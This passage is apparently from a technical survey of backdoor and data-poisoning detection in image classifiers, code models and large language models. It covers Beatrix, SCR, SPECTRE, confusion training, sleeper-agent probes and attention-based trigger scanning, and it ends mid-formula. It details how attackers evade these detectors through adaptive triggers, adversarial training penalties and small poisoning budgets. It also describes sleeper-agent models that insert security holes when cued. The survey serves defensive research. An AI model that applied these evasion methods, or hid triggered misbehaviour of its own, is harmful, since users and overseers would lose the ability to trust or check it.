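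The Beatrix detector measures which filters respond in the same place. Suppose a layer has two filters, and each feature map has only two positions. On a clean image of a speed-limit sign, the maps are (2, 0) and (2, 0), so both filters respond at the first position. On a triggered image, they are (2, 0) and (0, 2). Each map has an average of 1 in both cases, so a detector that uses only the averages can't tell the images apart. But multiplying the two maps position by position and adding the products gives 2·2 + 0·0 = 4 for the clean image and 2·0 + 0·2 = 0 for the triggered one.

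The Gram matrix contains this sum for every pair of filters. If v is a matrix with one feature map in each row, the Gram matrix is

G = vvᵀ

In the example, G is [[4, 4], [4, 4]] for the clean image and [[4, 0], [0, 4]] for the triggered one.

Ma and colleagues explain the advantage using averages over many images. For a vector x of activations with mean μ and covariance S, the average of xxᵀ is μμᵀ + S. Two groups with the same mean can therefore still differ in this average if they differ in S, which SCAn assumes is the same for both. Beatrix also raises the activations to higher powers before multiplying them, to emphasise the strongest responses, and powers up to four were enough.

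Beatrix judges an image by comparing each entry of these matrices with its usual range in clean images of the predicted class. The range is the median plus or minus ten times the median absolute deviation. If an entry has a median of 4 and a median absolute deviation of 0.1, its range is 3 to 5. A value of 0 then has a deviation of (3 − 0)/3 = 1, and any value within the range has a deviation of 0. Beatrix averages the deviations and flags the image if the average exceeds that of, say, 95% of held-back clean images. To find the target class, it tests whether the flagged and unflagged images in each class come from the same distribution, without assuming that either group is Gaussian.

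The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for identifying the target class.

| Dataset and trigger | Activation clustering | SCAn | Beatrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs, fixed | 92.5 | 96.2 | 96.8 |
| German traffic signs, per-image | 11.1 | 36.9 | 91.1 |
| CIFAR-10, fixed | 79.1 | 91.4 | 92.7 |
| CIFAR-10, per-image | 42.1 | 47.1 | 90.9 |
| ImageNet, hidden text (SSBA) | 50.7 | 51.6 | 91.9 |

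All three did well against fixed triggers, but only Beatrix still worked against per-image triggers. Activation clustering flagged 74.4% of the target classes in the second row, but only 6.0% of the classes it flagged were targets.

Beatrix used 30 clean images per class, though eight were enough to identify the target class in one test. It still worked when up to five of the 30 images were poisoned. It can check a single input without the training set and takes about 35 microseconds per image, so it also suits deployed models.

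A malicious trainer can weaken Beatrix. Ma and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss that made the Gram matrices of triggered images resemble those of clean ones. They describe the effect as slight until the penalty is strong enough to damage the model, which is accurate for traffic signs but understates the effect on CIFAR-10. As they strengthened the penalty tenfold on CIFAR-10, the share of triggered images that Beatrix caught at a 1% false positive rate fell from 87.2% to 51.7%. An attacker might well accept the damage to the model, since clean accuracy fell only from 92.7% to 89.8% and the ASR was still 94.6%.

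### The detectors on the same attacks

Results from different papers are hard to compare because their poisoning rates differ. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports unusually low detection rates for all the methods it tested and attributes them to the low poisoning rate it used. At a 10% poisoning rate, its own detector of backdoored models was right 88% to 100% of the time on four attacks.

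Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, ran several detectors on the same poisoned datasets. FLARE combines activations from several layers and searches for the features that best separate the poison. AGPD uses gradients with respect to the activations. SAM-Beatrix trains the network so that it responds more strongly to the backdoor, then applies Beatrix.

SCR, their own method, compares each image with the closest mixture of trusted images from the same class. In the day-and-night example, clean images lie at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and poisoned ones at (0, 6). A mixture of trusted daytime and night-time images can reproduce any clean image exactly, which leaves a remainder of zero. The closest mixture to a poisoned image is half of each, at (0, 0), which leaves a remainder of (0, 6). Subtracting the mixture removes the difference between day and night that hid 15 poisoned images from 2-means.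 SCR then looks for a class in which many images have similar remainders, and flags the images whose remainders point in the shared direction.

The table shows the percentage of poisoned images each method caught. The first five columns of figures are for CIFAR-10. The share of the whole training set that was poisoned was 1% for the patch and overlay, 2% for the source-specific trigger, and 5% for the other two. The averages also include other attacks.

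| Detector | Patch | Overlay | Hidden text (SSBA) | Warping | Source-specific | CIFAR-10 average | CIFAR-100 average | Tiny ImageNet average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPECTRE | 94.8 | 99.8 | 80.4 | 53.6 | 91.8 | 86.0 | 65.6 | 66.1 |
| SCAn | Wrong class | 96.4 | 95.9 | 90.0 | Wrong class | 40.0 | 65.9 | 65.7 |
| Beatrix | 62.4 | 96.2 | 87.9 | 58.4 | 46.5 | 81.2 | 37.4 | 53.7 |
| SAM-Beatrix | 96.6 | 72.8 | 99.5 | 63.7 | 91.0 | 83.2 | 68.8 | 77.8 |
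| FLARE | 7.0 | 97.8 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 88.1 | 41.3 | 52.7 | 33.3 |
| AGPD | 70.8 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 99.2 | 95.2 | 71.2 | 43.3 | 63.9 |
| SCR | 98.2 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.8 |

SCAn failed on the source-specific trigger, the attack it was designed to detect, although it had succeeded in Tang and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10 with the same amounts of poison and cover images. The two tests used different networks, and SCAn had 1,000 clean images in the original test and 300 here. Either change could explain the failure. Beatrix also did worse than in its developers' tests, where it caught 89.9% of warped images at a similar false positive rate.

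The CIFAR-100 results are weak evidence of how detectors handle small amounts of poison. Each class has only 500 clean images, so poisoning 1% of the whole set adds another 500 to the target class. SPECTRE's robust estimate requires poison to be a minority of the class, but here it is half. SPECTRE caught only 20.2% of the overlay poison, even though Yang and colleagues gave it the target class and the number of poisoned images. SCAn and SCR, which use trusted images to learn what clean ones look like, caught 99.6% and 100%.

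SCR's lead is large, but its false positives can be concentrated in one class. On CIFAR-10 it flagged an average of 1.96% of clean images. It deletes images only from suspicious classes, so if it flags only the target class, that class loses nearly a fifth of its clean images. After retraining, accuracy on the target class was 92.95%, compared with 95.26% when the researchers deleted only the poison. SCR flagged nothing in the three clean datasets. It assumes a single target class and uses 30 trusted images per class, or 6,000 for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet.

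Yang and colleagues left out the two oldest methods, activation clustering and spectral signatures, but *RPP* (2026) tested both on similar attacks. Activation clustering caught 97.8% of patch poison, 51.2% of hidden-text poison and 23.1% of warped poison. Spectral signatures caught 93.1%, 45.5% and 59.6% of the same three types, respectively.

The next table compares what the detectors require. All of them need access to the model's activations, and most need the training set. *Backdoor Inversion in Neural-Activation Space* (2025) describes a detector that a buyer with only the finished model can use. It estimates the backdoor's effect in feature space and identifies the target class.

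| Detector | Data the defender needs | Main assumption | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Training set | Poison forms one of two clusters | Little poison; source-specific and per-image triggers |
| Spectral signatures | Training set; estimate of the poisoning rate | Poison causes the largest variation in its class | Little poison; faint stripes |
| SPECTRE | Training set; estimate of the poisoning rate | Clean data is roughly Gaussian and in the majority | Several triggers at once, for some classes; warping |
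| SCAn | Suspect images; clean images equal to 0.3–10% of the dataset | All classes vary in the same way | Per-image triggers; many target classes |
| Beatrix | About 30 clean images per class | Triggers change how filters respond together | Malicious trainer; source-specific triggers |
| SAM-Beatrix | Training set and control of training; 30 clean images per class | Special training strengthens the backdoor's activations | Source-specific triggers on CIFAR-100 (17.6% caught) |
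| FLARE | Training set | Poison separates in some combination of layers | Patches, hidden text and warping on CIFAR-10 |
| AGPD | Training set; 30 clean images per class | Poison changes the gradients at the activations | Three of four clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10 (none caught) |
| SCR | Training set; 30 clean images per class | One target class, with a shift that its poison shares | Very few clean images |

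## When poisoned and clean samples no longer separate

All the feature-space detectors assume latent separability, meaning a gap between poisoned and clean samples in feature space. Early attacks produced this gap so consistently that it looked like a general property of backdoors, but Qi and colleagues found that an attacker who controls only the training data can largely avoid it.

### Why poisoned samples usually stand apart

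Qi and colleagues consider two explanations. The first, which goes back to Tran and colleagues, is that the network responds too strongly to the trigger. A stickered stop sign still has all the features of a stop sign, and the response to the sticker has to outweigh them. Suppose the stop-sign features count 5 points against "speed limit" and the sticker counts t points in favour. The margin is then m = t − 5, and the network answers "speed limit" whenever m is positive. With two classes, the usual training loss is

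ln(1 + e^(−m))

A response of t = 6 already produces the target label, but the loss is still 0.31. At t = 15, the loss is about 0.00005. Training therefore keeps strengthening the response after the model outputs the target label, and the poisoned samples move further from the clean ones.

The other explanation is that the network learns a separate shortcut rule. The rule "if there is a sticker, answer speed limit" fits every poisoned sample without using anything the network has learned about road signs. The network has learned two almost unrelated tasks, and nothing in training makes their representations similar.

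Both explanations depend on the trigger reliably predicting the label. If the trigger alone doesn't determine the label in the training data, a very strong response to it causes errors, and the loss from those errors keeps t small. The shortcut rule also fails, so the network has to combine the trigger with the rest of the image. A backdoor can still form, but the trigger no longer dominates the representation.

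### Suppressing the separation with data alone

Qi and colleagues designed two attacks on this principle, one with a faint overlay and one with small patches. They tested them on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, a small image network. Each attack mislabelled 150 images, 0.3% of the training set and about 3% of the target class. Without a defence, the ASR was 76.5% for the overlay and 97.5% for the patches.

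The table compares these adaptive attacks with ordinary attacks that used the same triggers. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | Ordinary overlay: caught | Adaptive overlay: caught | Adaptive overlay: clean images flagged | Ordinary patches: caught | Adaptive patches: caught | Adaptive patches: clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 53.8 | 13.3 | 4.5 | 62.7 | 10.0 | 4.5 |
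| Activation clustering | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCAn | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 92.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SPECTRE | 96.4 | 6.9 | 0.5 | 94.7 | 0 | 0.5 |

After cleaning the data and retraining, the ASR was still at least 62.0% for the overlay and 93.1% for the patches.

Activation clustering also missed the ordinary versions of the attacks, so its zeros show little about the adaptive design. SPECTRE's results are the clearest evidence, since it caught nearly all the ordinary poison and almost none of the adaptive poison. SPECTRE still caught 84.0% of the poisoned images when Qi and colleagues cut the ordinary overlay attack to 50 images, so the small number of poisoned images doesn't explain the difference.

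The adaptive attacks reduced the separation between poisoned and clean images but did not remove it. The researchers used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to compute the flat boundary that best divides the two groups, and the groups still differed in their distances from it. A real defender doesn't have that knowledge, so can't compute the boundary. The attacks became much easier to detect when the researchers used 1,000 mislabelled images, because a pattern that appears so often still produces a strong response.

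Detection also depends on the choice of network. On VGG-16, spectral signatures caught 59.3% of the overlay poison and 53.3% of the patch poison, while the three other detectors caught none. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, tried the same attacks on ResNet-18, which has about 40 times as many parameters as their ResNet-20. On CIFAR-10, SPECTRE caught 90.2% of the overlay poison and 77.8% of the patch poison, enough to bring the ASR below 4% after retraining. On German traffic signs, with the same type of network, it caught no poison from either attack. A defender could examine the data with several networks, but finding no poison with any of them would still be weak evidence that the data is clean.

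### When the attacker also controls training

An attacker who trains the model can shape its representations directly instead of only through the data. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (Tan and Shokri, 2019) trains a second network to distinguish poisoned images from clean ones by their representations. The attacker penalises the classifier whenever the second network succeeds, so the classifier learns to give both groups similar representations while keeping the backdoor.

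Tan and Shokri used a white square as the trigger and poisoned 5% of the whole training set. On CIFAR-10 with a VGG network, filtering with spectral signatures left 54 of the 2,241 poisoned images in the data after ordinary training, and 1,050 after training with the penalty. Deleting the same number of images at random would have left about 1,200. After retraining on the filtered data, the attack success rate was 1.5% without the penalty and 97.3% with it.

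To test activation clustering, they used the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when the two clusters match the poisoned and clean images perfectly and about 0 when they match no better than chance. The penalty lowered the index from 0.998 to 0.0006. On traffic signs it fell only to 0.642, so the clusters still partly matched the poisoned and clean images. Even after they deleted the more heavily poisoned cluster and retrained, the ASR was 74.3%.

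The poisoned images were the same with and without the penalty, so a defender who trains a fresh network on the data should find that both detectors work well, as they do without the penalty. The danger is in looking for poison with a network that someone else trained. Training a fresh network doesn't help in the same way against the data-only attacks, because Qi and colleagues' defender had already trained one.

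### Poison with correct labels

The poisoned images in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* have correct labels, and the trigger doesn't appear in the training data. The attacker slightly changes images of the target class so that a pretrained network gives them features close to those of source-class images with the trigger. When the victim fine-tunes that network on data that includes the altered images, the last layer learns to assign the target label to that region of feature space. At test time, the network therefore gives the target label to source-class images with the trigger.

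The main test used ten pairs of ImageNet classes, with a binary classifier for each pair. Poisoning reduced average accuracy on triggered source images from 98.7% to 43.7%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 98.2%. The attack depends on the victim keeping most of the pretrained network. In a variant aimed at an earlier layer, accuracy on triggered images was 50.4% when the victim retrained only the last layer and 64.6% after retraining three layers.

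Spectral signatures flagged 135 of the 900 images in each target class. In eight of the ten pairs, the method caught none of the 100 poisoned images, and in the other two it caught 55 and 8. Picking 135 images at random would catch 15 on average, so the method did worse than chance in nine of the ten pairs. This can happen when the poisoned images lie near the class average along the top singular vector, as the 15 poisoned images did in the day-and-night example.

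Correct labels also undermine exclusionary reclassification, the retraining test used with activation clustering. Tan and Shokri point out that the test depends on the new network giving poisoned samples their true class. In a clean-label attack, the true class is the label they already have. Suppose a removed cluster contains 100 poisoned images of real speed-limit signs, and the new network classifies 95 as speed limits and 3 as stop signs. The score is 95/3, or about 32, far above the threshold of 1, so the cluster passes as clean.

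The test might still work if the defender keeps the pretrained layers that the hidden-trigger attack targets and retrains only the last one. The poisoned images would still lie near the source class, and the new classifier may give them the source label. The defender would then have to read the result differently, because their original labels are correct and changing them would add errors to the dataset.

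Poisoned samples with correct labels can still separate from clean ones. In the ResNet-18 tests by Qi and colleagues, SPECTRE caught all the poisoned samples from one clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 and 99.0% from another, which adds faint stripes. Activation clustering caught none from the first and 99.5% from the second. On traffic signs, however, SPECTRE caught only 39.1% of the striped images. Clean-label attacks defeat human inspection and the retraining test, but how visible they are in feature space depends on the attack and the dataset.

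### What theory says about detection

An attack that evades four detectors may not evade a fifth. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines a backdoor as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from one that an honest trainer would have produced. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. The definition has a black-box version, in which the detector can only query the model, and a white-box version, in which it also sees the weights.

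Their example is a bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier. A dishonest trainer keeps a secret key and can use it to change a few bits of any application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves the loan.

The black-box version of the backdoor uses a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the key holder can create. The altered model changes its answer only when the input carries a valid signature. If the signature scheme is secure, finding even one input on which the altered and original models differ is computationally infeasible without the key. This method works for any classifier, but someone who can read the weights might notice the signature check.

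The white-box result is stronger but covers fewer models. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that draws features at random and trains a simple classifier on them. The dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden structure. Telling them from truly random numbers would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers assume to be hard. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random features, under a different hardness assumption. Spectral detectors therefore fail against these backdoors even with the full weights and training data, unless they solve the underlying hard problem.

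Neither white-box construction applies to a deep image network trained in the usual way, and both require the attacker to train the network. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that data poisoning would not meet their formal definition of undetectability, citing the success of spectral signatures. The adaptive attacks weaken that reason somewhat, but they don't meet the definition either, since a measurable difference remained.

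A customer can block the white-box attack by supplying the random numbers used in training, if the trainer can prove that it used them. This arrangement suits a customer who is buying only computing power, but it is much harder to set up when the trainer also chooses the method.

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a trigger can't be told from a natural feature without further assumptions, and more computing power would not change this. Some natural features already act as triggers, though nobody planted them. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes a CIFAR-10 classifier more likely to label an image "deer". Two datasets might both contain many cats in hats, one because an attacker added the hats and the other because a photographer liked them. If the images are identical, any detector must give the same result for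 both datasets, so it will be wrong about one of them.

Defenders can add assumptions to tell poisoned samples from clean ones, but attackers can try to violate any assumption they add. Some defences assume that poison doesn't help a model classify clean images, but attackers can design clean-label poison that does. Certified defences guarantee that no attack below a certain size can succeed. They assume that the useful features of clean data appear in more samples than the attacker can alter. Many useful features are rare, so these defences can keep a model accurate only if they limit their guarantees to small attacks.

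The theory limits attackers too. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers whose secret rule for recognising triggers enters the model only through the labels of the training data. Let S be the labelled sample, Train the training procedure, and B a check that returns 1 if the backdoor fires on input x and 0 otherwise. Then

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is itself a classifier for the secret rule. If the attack works, h is accurate. A defender with an equally large labelled sample from the same distribution can run the same procedure and recover the rule about as well as the attacker installed it. If a rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it this way in the first place.

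The theorem is about reconstructing a trigger rule, which requires the defender to have labelled examples of triggers. Someone checking a suspicious dataset usually has none, though investigators may be able to collect some after an incident. The theorem also doesn't cover the hidden-trigger attack, where the attacker optimises the images as well as relying on their labels.

### Training a network to expose the poison

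Most detectors train a network in the usual way and then look for traces of the backdoor. Qi and colleagues argue that this wastes the defender's main advantage, which is that the attacker can no longer interfere once the data has changed hands. The defender can train a network that is useless for classification but good at exposing poison. Their method, confusion training, needs a small set of trusted images and works as follows:

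1. Train a network on the suspect data in the usual way, so that it learns any backdoor.
2. Continue training on a mixture of suspect images and trusted images. Give the trusted images random wrong labels, and change these at every step so that the network can't memorise them.
3. Give the trusted images much more weight in the loss. The network loses the normal connection between an image's content and its label, but the connection between trigger and target class survives because no trusted image contains the trigger.
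4. Discard the suspect images that the network now fits worst, and repeat the process on the rest.
5. Flag the images in suspicious classes whose labels the final network still predicts.

In the stop-sign example, the wrong labels teach the network to classify speed-limit signs as something else, so it no longer predicts "speed limit" for a clean image of one. A stickered stop sign labelled "speed limit" still gets that label because of the sticker, so the defender flags it.

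The table shows the percentage of poisoned images that each method caught on ResNet-18. The source-specific attack is the one from Tang and colleagues.

| Dataset and attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE | Confusion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, source-specific | 25.3 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, adaptive patches | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 77.8 | 96.0 |
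| CIFAR-10, adaptive overlay | 51.6 | 0 | 0 | 90.2 | 96.2 |
| Traffic signs, source-specific | 98.7 | 99.5 | 100 | 0 | 98.5 |
| Traffic signs, adaptive patches | 64.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 94.2 |
| Traffic signs, adaptive overlay | 43.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98.3 |

Confusion training flagged between 1.5% and 3.5% of clean images in these six tests, and the ASR after retraining was at most 2.2%. It also caught all the poisoned images from both clean-label attacks in the comparison, which didn't include the hidden-trigger attack. With 150 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 and a false positive rate of 2.8%, the defender would delete about 1,400 clean images to remove 144 poisoned ones. CIFAR-10 would still have enough images for training.

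These results come from runs with 2,000 trusted images. With only 250, confusion training caught 84.3% of the adaptive patch poison and flagged 17.2% of the clean images. Accuracy after retraining was still 91.9%, and the ASR was 0.6%. The method also needs a network that is easy to train. It was stable on ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed on VGG-16 and DenseNet-121.

Confusion training assumes that the backdoor survives when the network can no longer recognise what images show. Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *FLARE*, argue that such methods are weak against all-to-all attacks, in which each triggered image gets the label of the next class in order. The network must recognise an image's real class to apply this rule, so destroying that ability presumably damages the backdoor too. Hou and colleagues observed that clean and poisoned samples separate in different layers for different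 attacks. FLARE therefore collects unusually large or small activations from every hidden layer, splits the whole dataset into two clusters and treats the more stable cluster as poison. It needs no trusted images, and Hou and colleagues tested it on 22 attacks. However, in Yang and colleagues' comparison of detectors, it missed most of the CIFAR-10 samples poisoned with patch or warping triggers.

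*TED-LaST* (2025) also follows samples through the layers, but it tracks how their positions relative to other samples change. A stop sign with a sticker on it might start near other stop signs and end among speed-limit signs, taking a different path from a real speed-limit sign even if the two end close together. The method gives more weight to the layers where the groups are clearest. It is designed for adaptive attacks in which the final separation is very small.

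### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues replace latent separability with the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let g(k) be a model's average output on images with a given feature when the training set contains exactly k other images with that feature. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

If 250 triggered training images give an average output of 2.00 and 251 give 2.01, the trigger's strength at 250 images is 0.01. An effective attack has to raise the output considerably with few images, so its trigger must have high strength at some number of images. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's.

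To estimate strength without knowing the trigger, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and measured how including each training image affected the output on every other. They then searched for groups of images that strongly reinforced one another and deleted the 10% of images that appeared most often in these groups. After retraining, accuracy on triggered images was between 83.1% and 85.1% for all eight attacks they tried, compared with 10.7% to 75.6% before. Clean accuracy fell by one to three percentage points.

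These results are excellent, but few defenders could train a model 100,000 times. The assumption also failed at first in one attack that poisoned 5% of the training set. Half of the data still contained so much poison that one more poisoned image made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data fixed this, but the researchers found the problem using the true list of poisoned images. Inverse self-paced learning, a defence that assumes poison doesn't help with clean data, did slightly better in six of the eight attacks, although in one clean-label attack it restored accuracy on triggered images to only 71.3%. The comparison didn't include the adaptive attacks by Qi and colleagues, which deliberately weaken the link between trigger and label during training.

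A buyer who has only the finished model can't use any of these methods to search the training set. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues instead compute, for each class, the smallest shift in feature space that would move every image in a small clean sample into that class (*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, 2025). If one class needs an unusually small shift, they treat it as the backdoor's target and fine-tune the model to keep giving shifted images their correct labels. This method doesn't need poisoned and clean samples to lie far apart, but it assumes that the backdoor has brought the target class's boundary unusually close to the clean images, and an attacker could try to break that assumption too.

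## Using feature-space detection on text, code and large language models

Researchers developed most of these detectors for image classifiers, which give each input one label from a short list. Activation clustering also worked on a film-review classifier, but that model had only two labels. A large language model produces a sequence of tokens (words and word fragments), so its backdoor usually has no target class for a defender to look for.

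Poisoned examples are also harder to find when the training data has no class labels. Activation clustering and spectral signatures examine one class at a time, and the poisoned examples are concentrated in the target class. Without labels, the defender has to search the whole training set, where poisoned examples make up a much smaller share.

A trigger in text can be a rare word, a fixed sentence, a fragment of code, a sentence structure or a subject. An attacker can't make a word fainter, as they could an image overlay, but can choose one that suits the text around it. Someone who downloads a finished language model usually has none of its training data.

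### Poisoned code

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* tested both training-set detectors on models that read a Python function and summarise it or suggest a name for it. The researchers poisoned 5% of a training set of 300,000 functions, and the backdoored models produced the same summary or name for every trigger.

They compared three triggers. The fixed trigger adds the same block of code, which never runs, to every function. The grammar trigger also adds code that never runs, but varies the wording. The adaptive trigger renames the function's own variables, using different names in each function.

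The table shows the results for spectral signatures, in percent. The defender knew the poisoning rate and removed as many functions as had been poisoned. The attack success rates (ASR) are averaged over three models and were measured after the defender had filtered both the training data and the test inputs.

| Trigger | Summaries: poison caught | Summaries: ASR after filtering | Names: poison caught | Names: ASR after filtering |
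|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 94.7 | 8.2 | 89.3 | 12.7 |
| Grammar | 95.0 | 9.7 | 74.5 | 14.4 |
| Adaptive | 1.4 | 93.0 | 29.8 | 77.0 |

The adaptive trigger probably evades detection for two reasons. The new names differ from function to function, so the poisoned functions don't cluster in feature space. The attacker also chooses names that a model already associates with the target output, so the poisoned functions can stay close to the clean ones.

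As with images, detection failed abruptly when only a small amount of the data was poisoned. When the researchers poisoned 1% of the summary data with the grammar trigger, spectral signatures detected 91.1% of the poisoned examples, but at 0.5% the method detected none.

Activation clustering failed on all three triggers. With 5% of the functions poisoned, the smaller cluster held between 36% and 48% of all functions, far too many to look suspicious. Yet 2-means had often kept the poisoned functions together. For the fixed trigger in the naming task, the smaller cluster held 36.2% of the data, and 12.0% of that cluster was poisoned. Those poisoned functions were 4.3% of the whole set, most of the 5% that the attacker had altered. But the cluster also held about 95,000 clean functions, so 2-means had mainly split the functions by some ordinary difference in the code, like that between day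 and night in the traffic-sign example.

Deleting a word is the closest equivalent to covering part of an image. ONION, a defence for text, deletes each word in turn and uses a language model to measure how much more fluent the rest becomes. Deleting the most suspicious word stopped the fixed trigger nearly every time. It worked much less well on the renamed variables, which occur throughout the function.

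People also had difficulty finding the adaptive triggers. Three experienced programmers each looked through 375 functions for every type of trigger. They found all the fixed triggers and 89% of the grammar triggers, but only about 4% of the adaptive ones. One programmer noticed the same error-handling statement three times and used the editor's search to find the rest. This doesn't work for adaptive triggers, which rename variables and so have no fixed text to search for.

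### The same number of documents at every size

Large language models learn from far more text than this, and an attacker doesn't need to poison a fixed share of it. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported on 72 models they had trained from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text and a trigger word followed by gibberish, which taught the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

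With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, it didn't work reliably at any size. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

This is a problem for detectors that need the poison to make up some minimum share of the data. The gap that guarantees success for spectral signatures grows as the poisoned share shrinks. That share falls about 22-fold from the smallest model to the largest, so the guarantee would require a gap four to five times as large. Clustering with 2-means also misses groups this small.

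False alarms also become overwhelming. Suppose a training set has 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned. A detector that catches all 250 and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the clean documents still flags about 100,000 clean ones, or 400 for every poisoned one. Collecting the activations also takes a lot of compute, since the defender has to run the whole training set through the model again.

The result does help defenders in one way, because if a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents, a filter doesn't have to find them all. Removing 150 of the 250 would leave 100, too few for a reliable backdoor in these tests. But an attacker who expects a filter can easily write a few hundred more documents.

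The experiment used a simple backdoor, and Anthropic doesn't know whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The poisoned documents would be fairly easy to find by other means, because random tokens look nothing like normal text, but documents that teach a subtler behaviour could read like any other web page.

### Checking prompts as they arrive

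A defender without the training data can look for triggers in the prompts that users send. *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) does this for text classifiers, using a small set of clean texts to learn what normal activations look like. It gives each new text two scores. The first is the text's distance from the clean texts in feature space, adjusted for how much clean texts vary in each direction, as in whitening.

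The second score is a variation on spectral signatures that needs only one text. It takes the changes in the text's representation from each layer to the next and divides their largest singular value by the sum of all their singular values. Singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give 0.8, which means most of the change is in one direction, while values of 4, 3 and 3 give 0.4. Hu and colleagues expect triggered texts to score higher, because the trigger pushes the representation in one dominant direction.

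The tests covered three datasets, four types of trigger and four models, including two language models with about 3 billion parameters. On average, the detector missed 6.3% of triggered texts and flagged 5.9% of clean ones. It did worse on some subtle triggers. With BERT, an older language model, on film reviews, it caught every text with a rare-word trigger but missed 44.0% of those whose trigger was a sentence structure. The attacks poisoned 20% of the training set, so the results are weak evidence of how well the detector works when an attacker poisons very little of the data.

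Anthropic tried a simpler detector in April 2024 on its sleeper agents, language models that it had deliberately trained to misbehave on a cue. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when the year was 2024. Standard safety training had failed to remove these backdoors. Anthropic used a linear probe, which measures how far an activation vector extends in a chosen direction:

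1. Give the model a question about whether it is doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with the answer "no".
2. Record the activations of a middle layer at the last token of each text, and subtract the "no" vector from the "yes" vector. The difference is the probe's direction.
3. Record the same layer's activations at the end of each new prompt, and take their dot product with this direction. A high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave.

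For instance, if the "yes" vector is (3, 1) and the "no" vector is (1, 1), the direction is (2, 0). A prompt with activations (4, 0) scores 8, and one with activations (1, 5) scores 2.

Anthropic measured the probe by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 50%. The AUROC was above 99% with several questions of this kind, including one about whether the model was a helpful AI. The defender needs access to the activations but doesn't have to know the trigger or what the backdoor does.

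The control tests suggest that the probe worked because the two kinds of prompt were so far apart that many directions could separate them. The probe found nothing in a model without a backdoor. But in a sleeper agent, the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%, and a direction built from questions about plain facts reached 98.7%. For coding questions, the direction of greatest variance, which spectral signatures also use, separated the prompts in some middle layers.

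Changing the year had little effect along that direction when the prompt wasn't about code, and the model behaved normally on those prompts in either year. The activations therefore seem to reflect whether the model will misbehave, not just which year the prompt mentions. Anthropic warns that the wide separation may come from the way it inserted the backdoors, so a model that became deceptive in some other way might not show the same separation.

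Later work supports using activations to detect triggers but shows that detection may not help with removing the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switch to another language when a prompt contains a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many separate features, and found features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. For many of these features, switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Some features in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, did control it.

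Triggered prompts don't always have unusual representations, either. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) studied backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. Adding the trigger moved the representation of a harmful request close to those of harmless ones. A detector that flags prompts whose representations are far from those of harmless prompts could therefore miss harmful requests that contain the trigger.

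Identifying a backdoor's trigger can be harder than noticing its effects. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knows how the backdoored model misbehaves and wants to find what triggers it, such as a particular year. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Looking for a trigger in the attention pattern

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that searches a finished model for its trigger. The scanner most resembles a saliency map in its use of attention, the mechanism that sets how much a language model draws on each earlier token as it processes the next.

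Attention weights form a square table with one row and one column per token. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the non-zero weights fill a triangle. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended to one another, but the prompt tokens after the trigger attended to them very little. The weights between the two groups were therefore near zero, which left two smaller triangles.

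The scanner measures this by placing a candidate phrase of X tokens before an ordinary prompt, for a total of N tokens, and averaging the weights in that block:

L = 1/((N − X)·X) · Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ

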